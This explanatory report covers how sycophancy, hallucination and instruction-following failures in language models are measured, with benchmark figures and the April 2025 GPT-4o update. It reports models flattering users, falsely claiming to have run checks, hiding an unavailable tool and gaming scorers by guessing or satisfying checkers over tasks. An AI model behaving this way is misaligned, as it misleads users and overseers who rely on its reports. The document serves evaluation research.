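*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either readily took their side or did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more, so a preference comparison would have favoured the model that gave them worse advice.

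Training on these preferences can make a model give flawed answers more often. In RLHF, developers usually build a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will like. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in an idealised version of this process, light training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect.

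Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user increased on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and decreased on the others. Human feedback therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, and optimising for it made the model more truthful on them.

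A small bias can grow considerably during training. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters choose one type of answer 53% of the time when an unbiased group would choose it 50% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives that type an advantage of about 0.12. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of producing it by

e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. A model that used to agree with the user half the time would, other things being equal, now agree 77% of the time. If the developer then compares the new model with the old one using raters who have the same bias, the fault will raise the win rate.

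Who does the rating may matter. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. A second person might not share the belief. But Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider may therefore be better than the user at judging whether an answer is true, but worse at judging whether it met the user's need.

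### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI began using these ratings as an additional reward signal while training an update to GPT-4o. This seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert argues that people press thumbs-down in frustration, but that it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up, and that a reward based on thumbs-up was probably too easy to exploit.

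In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the decision to release the update, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

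The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the problem. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, testers had doubts and the company went ahead because its metrics were good.

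OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

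The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The A/B test had therefore probably compared a very sycophantic model with a somewhat sycophantic one, so users' preferences could not have revealed the fault both models shared.

The A/B test may have measured user preferences correctly, though people often cite the episode as proof that those preferences are misleading. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have still liked the update. Lambert raises the possibility that the updated model was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only when people wanted personal reflection or debate. If so, the mistake was to treat the update's popularity as enough reason to release it.

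The episode also does not establish exactly what caused the flattery. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The testers were right in this one case, but judging how much weight their doubts deserve would require knowing how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

The offline evaluations had generally looked good as well, but they included no test for sycophancy. A developer who ignored users' preferences and relied on those evaluations would have released the same model. The episode therefore counts against relying on any metric that doesn't measure the fault, whether the metric is based on votes or a fixed test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, three years before the update, so a suitable one was possible at the time.

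## Measuring hallucination

A hallucination is usually defined as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. To count hallucinations, a developer must also decide what to check each statement against. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", though the word in the prompt has only one. An *extrinsic* hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. The same model gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

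A hallucination test needs a stated reference, such as a document in the prompt or an answer key that was correct on a given date, so that the developer can exclude other kinds of false statement from the count. For example, if a company's annual report misprints its revenue as 48 million instead of 84 million, a model that summarises the report may repeat the 48. The summary is wrong about the company's revenue, but it matches its source, so the error came from the report. A model that names a mayor who left office last month may be repeating a fact that was true when its training data ended. The user is still misinformed, but the remedy is newer data or a web search, and a test can exclude such cases by putting a date in each question.

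False reports about the model's own work need a separate test, because the grader has to compare them with a record of what the model did. For example, a programming assistant might report that it ran all the checks when it ran none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies such false reports as deception. One of its tests counts misleading reports at the end of coding tasks, including false claims to have completed actions or run checks. In another, the task normally requires a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if it doesn't disclose this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on the first test and ten times as often on the second. A false report misleads the user with or without intent, but "deception" suggests intent, which these counts can't establish.

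### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 20 of which have no answer because they ask about, say, the plot of a novel that nobody wrote. Its responses contain 1,000 factual claims, of which 30 are false. Those 30 claims occur in 12 responses, and 8 of the 12 are replies to unanswerable questions. The model's error rate is then

- 3% per claim (30 of 1,000)
- 12% per response (12 of 100)
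- 40% per unanswerable question (8 of 20).

All three figures are correct, so a developer could advertise the rate per claim while a critic quotes the rate on unanswerable questions. The rate per claim suits an editor who will check a long draft line by line, while someone who will act on a whole answer needs the rate per response. The rate on unanswerable questions measures whether the model acknowledges that it can't answer, and is a poor measure of its factual knowledge.

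Nobody can convert one rate into another without knowing how errors cluster. If each claim had an independent chance p of being false, a response with n claims would contain at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 3% chance of being false and errors are independent, 26% of ten-claim responses will contain at least one false claim. The rate in the example is only 12% because errors tend to occur together. For instance, a response that describes a nonexistent novel tends to include made-up characters too.

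### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Abstention, in which a model says that it does not know, complicates the count further. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong | 36 | 4 |
| Abstained | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 36% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 36% | 6% |
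| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 10% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks A above B, although A gives nine times as many wrong answers. A's lead may come entirely from guessing, since B would have the same results if it guessed on the 36 questions it skipped and got 4 of them right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring of this kind makes hallucination persist. Their account begins with pretraining, when a model is first trained on a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. They prove that a model's rate of producing errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of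 birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but most of the tests developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is worthwhile even when c is only 1 in 365, as for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

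Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns on average

c − (1 − c) · k

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only when c is greater than k / (1 + k). If the developer wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, it sets k / (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

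A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% gives 9. At 75% the penalty is 3, though the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake. With a penalty of 1, model A scores 64 − 36, or 28, and model B scores 60 − 4, or 56. With a penalty of 9, A falls to −260 and B still has 24. B moves ahead once the penalty exceeds an eighth of a point, because A's extra guesses produced 4 more correct answers and 32 more errors.

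Earlier tests also penalised errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the question itself should state the penalty, because whether a guess is worthwhile depends on it. They also want the main benchmarks to include the penalty, since a specialised hallucination test that rewards caution has little effect if the same caution lowers a developer's scores on nine other tests.

The arithmetic is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker. Whether benchmark scoring has caused today's hallucinations depends on how hard developers train towards those scores, which the proof doesn't address. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible cause, reward models that learn people's preference for confident, fluent answers. If this accounts for much of the problem, new benchmark scoring rules would leave much of it in place. *The System Hallucination Scale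 (SHS)* (2026) lists a third explanation, a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Even so, a model that may abstain can avoid a false statement without knowing the right answer.

### Abstaining too much

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Abstention scoring pushes models in that direction by penalising wrong answers more heavily, so developers may end up with models that withhold answers they could have given correctly. For example, a nurse who gets no answer about a standard dose has to look it up, and may stop asking the model.

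The penalty t / (1 − t) does not itself reward needless abstention, because a model that abstains when its confidence is above t scores lower on average than if it had answered. But this holds only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time when its internal estimate is 60% will abstain far too often under a 75% threshold.

A developer can check for this by asking the skipped questions again with an instruction to give a best guess. If model B then gets 4 of its 36 right, its abstentions were well judged, but if it gets 27 right, it could have answered three quarters of them correctly. Kalai and colleagues propose a more general version, which compares accuracy and error rates across several thresholds set by the developer. They call a model that answers and abstains when appropriate *behaviourally calibrated*, and leave open whether existing models are.

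Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also loses information, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. "Probably 1887, but check the harbour records" is more useful than either an unqualified "1887" or a refusal, but a grader has to put it in one of the three categories. An invented birthday and an invented drug dose count equally as wrong answers. A developer could set a higher penalty for errors on medical questions, but someone would have to decide how much higher.

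### Short answers: AA-Omniscience

Short-answer tests avoid most disputes about what counts as a claim, because each question has one brief correct answer. A prominent test of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the firm replaced the original with version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, and the firm asks each model every question once, without search or other tools.

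The firm defines its hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the last row of the table for models A and B, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer.

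In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at "max" reasoning effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at "max" effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at "high". These rates differ widely even though the models' developers face much the same leaderboards, so rewards for guessing don't determine how often a model guesses.

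GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that more than half of the model's answers are false. For several models, wrong answers as a share of all questions can be calculated from the published accuracies and net scores. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded results.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
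|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model only learns new facts. Suppose model B learns the answers to 30 of the 36 questions it used to skip. It now gets 90 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 6, so its rate rises from 10% to 40% although it makes the same four mistakes. On version 1.1, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer would need the raw counts to tell how much of that increase comes from extra wrong answers.

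Large changes in hallucination rate are easier to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that fall must therefore come from GPT-6 Astra guessing less.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 31 more questions right per 100 than Gemini 4 Argon and about 10 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher unless a wrong answer loses more than about 3 points. With a 3-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than about 75% sure. Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly better for a pub quiz, but Gemini 4 Argon may be better for medical facts that nobody will check. This comparison assumes each model's present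 behaviour, and either might guess more or less often if the prompt stated the penalty.

The effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, also matters. Each developer has its own scale. "High" is the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), whereas Claude Opus 5.5 goes up to "max". Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a rate quoted without its setting could be off by a factor of almost three.

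The results also illustrate the objection about excessive abstention. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at 8%. On the older version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. By the firm's formula, MiniCPM5-1B skipped or got partly right 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The net score only partly guards against this, since a model that always abstains scores 0. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would therefore have ranked fourth.

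Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, with accuracy weighted twice as heavily. On those two components together, model B would score 10.5 of 15 points and model A 6.4. This change partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a main leaderboard that rewards caution.

Neither rate measures how often a chatbot misinforms its users, because the questions are deliberately hard and many chatbots can search the web. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but note that a model may still guess when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

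### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a legal memo has no single correct answer, so evaluators usually split the text into separate claims, check each one against a source document or the web, and count those that fail. OpenAI's per-claim figures for GPT-5 are an example. Checking claims by hand is slow, so developers mostly use another language model, which also makes mistakes.

Padding a response with safe statements also lowers the rate per claim. If a response makes ten claims and two are false, the rate is 20%. Adding ten safe statements, such as that Paris is in France, halves the rate without removing either error. Padding doesn't lower the rate per response, but that rate favours a model that writes very little, since a two-sentence biography makes few claims that could be false. Kalai and colleagues treat a response with one or more falsehoods as an error for simplicity,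 and say it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination as well.

A developer can test for hallucination and completeness together, so that a model can't pass by leaving things out. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of 120 legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a model has to produce the kind of documents a lawyer would deliver. Three language models check each document against a list of required points and the task's source files. A document that covers every point but contains a material hallucination gets zero, and one that avoids error by omitting a required point doesn't pass either. This strict scoring suits court filings, but it doesn't distinguish a memo with one invented case from a memo with twelve.

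### Conversations that users had flagged

Questions written to test for hallucination may not resemble what people ask. To get closer to real use, OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing a factual error. It removes identifying details, has the candidate model respond, and reports the share of responses that contain any factual error and the share that repeat the error the user had flagged.

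Checking only whether a model repeats a flagged error is easier than checking for any error, because the grader knows what to look for. But this check misses any new errors the model makes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones. The improvement was largest at settings that allow very little reasoning. The hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement is less reliable, since the company changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% within hours (Fortune, 2026).

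OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the test includes only conversations in which a model has already made an error. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern obscure topics, on which a model errs 40% of the time, and that it errs in 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1.4%. If users flag errors on both kinds of topic equally often, obscure topics make up 29% of the flagged conversations. If the same model were run again on the flagged conversations, it would err in about 12% of them, nearly nine times its overall rate.

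Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains too few of the mistakes that fooled people.

The way OpenAI selects conversations can also overstate a new model's improvement over earlier ones. If two models each err on 5% of questions, but on different ones, a test built entirely from the first model's mistakes would make the second look far better, although they are equally reliable. How far this applies to GPT-6 Astra depends on which earlier models made the flagged errors and how many of those errors GPT-5.6 Sol shares. A developer could correct for this by adding conversations in which users flagged the new model's errors, but the new model has no users before release.

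## Measuring instruction following and format drift

A response with no false statements can still be useless if it is in the wrong form. Suppose a charity asks a model to summarise donors' letters in at most 50 words. If a summary runs to 80 words, the model has ignored an instruction. If it has 48 words but omits that the donor wants to cancel, it meets the word limit but doesn't serve the instruction's purpose. An example of format drift would be a bold heading appearing on every summary after the charity switches to a new version of the model but keeps the same prompt.

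A program can detect the 80-word summary by counting words. Detecting the missing cancellation requires a grader that knows what the summary is for, and detecting the heading requires a comparison with earlier output. Some departures are acceptable. A model may be right to ignore a request that conflicts with its system prompt, and a format change that follows a user's saved preferences is not drift.

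People tend to overlook formatting errors because they read for meaning. Many programs exchange data in JSON, a format in which a donation might appear as `{"name": "Ana", "amount": 40}`. Few readers would notice an extra comma after the 40, and those who did would still know how much Ana gave. But a standard JSON parser, the software that reads JSON, would reject the whole record because of that comma, or because of a friendly sentence before the opening brace.

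### Instructions that a program can check

The simplest way to count ignored instructions is to test only those that a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark with 25 kinds of these instructions, including writing at least 400 words, using no commas and putting the whole answer in JSON. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more of these instructions.

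IFEval has two main scores. The per-instruction score is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and the per-prompt score is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. If a model answers ten prompts with two instructions each, and breaks one instruction in each of four prompts, it scores 80% per instruction but 60% per prompt. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% per instruction and 76.9% per prompt. The per-instruction score helps developers find weak skills, but the per-prompt score better reflects what users need, since a user who sets two conditions usually needs the model to meet both.

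Each score also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version counts a response as correct if it would pass without its first line, its last line or the asterisks that mark bold text. GPT-4's per-prompt score rose to 79.3% under the loose version. Zhou and colleagues added it because a strict program can wrongly fail a response, such as when the model puts a required closing phrase in bold. But the loose version also allows an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:", which breaks software that expects only data. A developer whose customers feed the output into programs should use the strict score.

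The gap between the two main scores widens as instructions accumulate. If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and its misses are independent, it meets all of them with probability

p^n

If a model meets each of ten constraints 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all ten in about 82% of responses (0.98^10). Nearly one response in five breaks at least one constraint. To meet all ten 98% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 99.8% of the time.

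Misses may cluster in the same responses, as false claims do. With ten constraints per prompt and a per-instruction score of 98%, the per-prompt score, or the share of responses that meet every constraint, could be anywhere from 80%, if no response misses more than one, to 98%, if the misses always occur together. A developer therefore has to measure the per-prompt score directly.

### Unfamiliar, reworded and combined instructions

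By 2025, leading models had little left to gain on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most had overfitted to its 25 kinds of constraints and had not learned to follow instructions in general. Models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on the paper's own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 new constraints. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Their training experiments are better evidence. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model whose training covered that range.

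Small changes to a familiar prompt can also cause failures. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three reword it, three add an unrelated instruction, and three alter the constraint or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt only 78.4% of the time.

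Some of that drop is expected, since ten attempts give more chances to fail than one. If failures were independent, a model that passes 95.9% of prompts would pass all ten versions only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases, but it still failed at least one version in more than a fifth of cases. Rewording reduced the pass rate least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the original and the three versions with an added instruction.

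Users often add conditions during a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which the user states up to three checkable constraints over 4 to 10 turns, and the final response has to satisfy them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4% of 1,245 tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, so impossible combinations of constraints do not explain the low scores. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

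The average pass rate was 33.4% on tasks with one constraint, 20.5% on tasks with two and 12.5% on tasks with three. If misses were independent, the rate with three constraints would have been about 4%, so misses again tended to occur together. Each added constraint still cut the pass rate by about two fifths.

Forgetting does not seem to be the cause, since the models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, and did no worse in ten-turn conversations than in four-turn ones. Much longer conversations may be different. Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, on which accuracy falls over 50 turns.

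Reasoning before answering raised the score of the open model Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its output several times longer. A developer therefore has to test a candidate at the reasoning setting that users will get.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on drafting long documents with up to 80 constraints, and scores each draft by the weighted share of constraints it meets. In some tasks each constraint applies to one section, and in others all of them apply to the whole text.

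| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The tasks in the right-hand column were harder, although they had far fewer constraints. The models also ranked differently on them, so a developer should test the kind of request its users make. The high scores in the middle column are averages over constraints, like IFEval's per-instruction score, so a draft that meets 96% of 50 equally weighted constraints still breaks two of them.

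### Where counting stops

A model can satisfy a checker by neglecting the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. A usable recipe will almost certainly repeat "the" or "add", so the model has to compromise on either the recipe or the rule. Most models favour the recipe, but models trained with the checking programs as a reward tend to favour the rule.

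This training raised the IFEval score of one small model, a version of Tülu 3, from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to make preference comparisons, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A developer who looked only at the instruction tests would have missed that decline, so preference comparisons and failure tests can be useful checks on each other. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a preference signal to the training reward. Goldstein and colleagues instead give most of the weight in their score to constraints that include the content required in each section, so a perfectly formatted draft with no substance scores close to zero.

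Programs can't check most of what people ask for. A program can measure the length of the sentences in a leaflet for twelve-year-olds, but not whether a twelve-year-old would understand it. For such requests, evaluators write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a language model marks as met or not met. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a public benchmark of 75 prompts for which experts wrote 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt. Rubrics capture more of what the user wants than a word count does, but they are expensive to write and their results depend on the grader.

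Xu and colleagues measured how much pass rates depend on the grader, using a second set of 1,471 tasks, most of whose criteria need a language model to judge them. They had three models grade the same responses. Changing the grader shifted a model's pass rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If a developer required a pass rate of 70%, a candidate could pass with one grader and fail with another. Comparing the candidate with the current model under the same grader is more reliable.

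Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on these tasks, but it also wrote them, and Xu and colleagues kept only those it could solve. It was also one of the three graders, and the most lenient one for 12 of the 14 models. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it follows such instructions best.

A *reference answer*, a good response written by a person, gives the grader something to compare a model's response with. An early example is *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,258 instructions in 11 categories. Its grader decides whether a model's response is better than that of a fixed baseline model. To choose the grading method, Lyu and colleagues collected four human judgements on each of 1,752 pairs of responses. Showing the grader, Llama 3.1 70B, a human answer raised its agreement with people from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text. For brainstorming, it lowered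 agreement from 65.3% to 62.5%, perhaps because equally good ideas can differ from the reference. HREF therefore chooses the method separately for each category. Its result is still a win rate, so it can't show when both models ignored an instruction.

Graders also differ widely in how easily a tempting answer misleads them. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) compared language models' judgements with human judgements of which of two responses followed an instruction better. GPT-4o matched the human judgement on 97.5% of ordinary pairs and 84.5% of adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 82.5% to 36.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Longer grading prompts did not necessarily help. Across 25 open models, the prompts from three well-known benchmarks produced less accurate judgements on average than a simple prompt that asked which response was better.

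### Readable, conforming, correct

Software that reads a model's output needs valid syntax, or the parser can't read it. The output must also conform to a *schema*, which lists the fields the software expects and the type of value each may hold, and the values must be correct. For example, a shop's software might expect a `delivery_date` field written as year, month and day. If a parcel will arrive on 4 March 2026, the field must contain that date in that format.

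| Output | Valid syntax | Fits the schema | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"delivery_date": "2026-03-04"` | No | – | – |
| `{"delivery": "4 March 2026"}` | Yes | No | – |
| `{"delivery_date": "2026-04-03"}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"delivery_date": "2026-03-04"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing bracket and the wrong field name stop the software, so someone will probably find out. The swapped day and month cause no error, and the shop gives the customer a delivery date that is a month too late.

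A developer can largely prevent the first two faults with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next piece of text that would break the schema, but this does not make the date correct. Constrained decoding is useful because even advanced models may produce malformed output, a finding that *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026) recounts from two earlier benchmarks: JSONSchemaBench, which tested models on thousands of real schemas, and StructEval, which tested them on more than 18 formats.

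Language models now have more trouble getting the values in structured output right than getting the format right. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy on the values inside it was 83.0% when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. A developer who reported only the share of valid outputs would miss most of these errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) defines the *wrong-valid-schema rate* to measure them, as the share of all outputs that fit the schema but fail the check on content. If 990 of 1,000 outputs fit the schema and 830 of those are also correct, the rate is 16%.

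### GPT-4's code in 2023

In the best-known case of format drift between versions, a model's score on a coding test fell even though the model may have been getting better at the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems and asked for only the code. They submitted each output unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a programming exercise website. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had wrapped its code in markers that format it for display in a chat window, and the judge could not run the code with the markers in it.

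A critical response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this test penalized the model for trying to be helpful and never checked whether the code was correct. A later version of the original paper includes that check. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% of the 50 problems and the March version still passed 52%. That rise from 26 problems to 35 could be partly luck, but the fall from 26 to 5 with the extra text left in is too large to be luck.

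As the objection says, the test did not show a loss of programming ability. But the prompt had asked for code only, and if a company had run the output automatically, its product would have broken. Even according to the response, a change in behaviour can break software when the model's abilities stay the same. A developer can avoid the dispute by reporting two pass rates, one for the raw output and one for the output after a stated clean-up.

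When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% in the March version to 0.5% in the June version, because the June version consistently capitalised the answer. Whether the capital letter matters depends on the program that reads the answer. The update also fixed some formatting problems. A question-answering tool built with LangChain, a software toolkit, had often been unable to read the March version's output, and its share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% in June.

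The most direct test for format drift is to run the current and candidate models on the same stored prompts and pass both sets of output to the program that will use them. The developer should list the cases that worked before and now fail, because totals can hide them. On medical exam questions, for example, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

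### The same rules, opposite effects

Changing the prompt can cause the same problem even when the model stays the same, as Anthropic found with its 100-word limit in Claude Code. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) studied this on a small scale with two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model did 30 tasks of three kinds with five versions of the prompt, one of which added generic rules to a minimal baseline. In extraction tasks, the model had to return details such as an invoice total in pure JSON. In document tasks, it had to answer from supplied text and cite it. The remaining tasks tested other instructions, such as writing an exact number of bullet points. The table shows how many tasks each model passed.

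| Task | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, with rules | Llama, baseline | Llama, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Documents | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Other instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tasks | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 44 of 90 |

Qwen's total barely changed, although the rules made its results much better on one kind of task and much worse on another. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the change harmless. The same rules slightly improved Llama's results on the document tasks, so a prompt that works with one model may need to be retested on another.

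Fuller instructions in the system prompt raised Qwen's extraction score to 30 of 30 but lowered its document score to 16. Another version told the models to respect each task's required format and sources, but Qwen's document score was 21, still below its baseline score.

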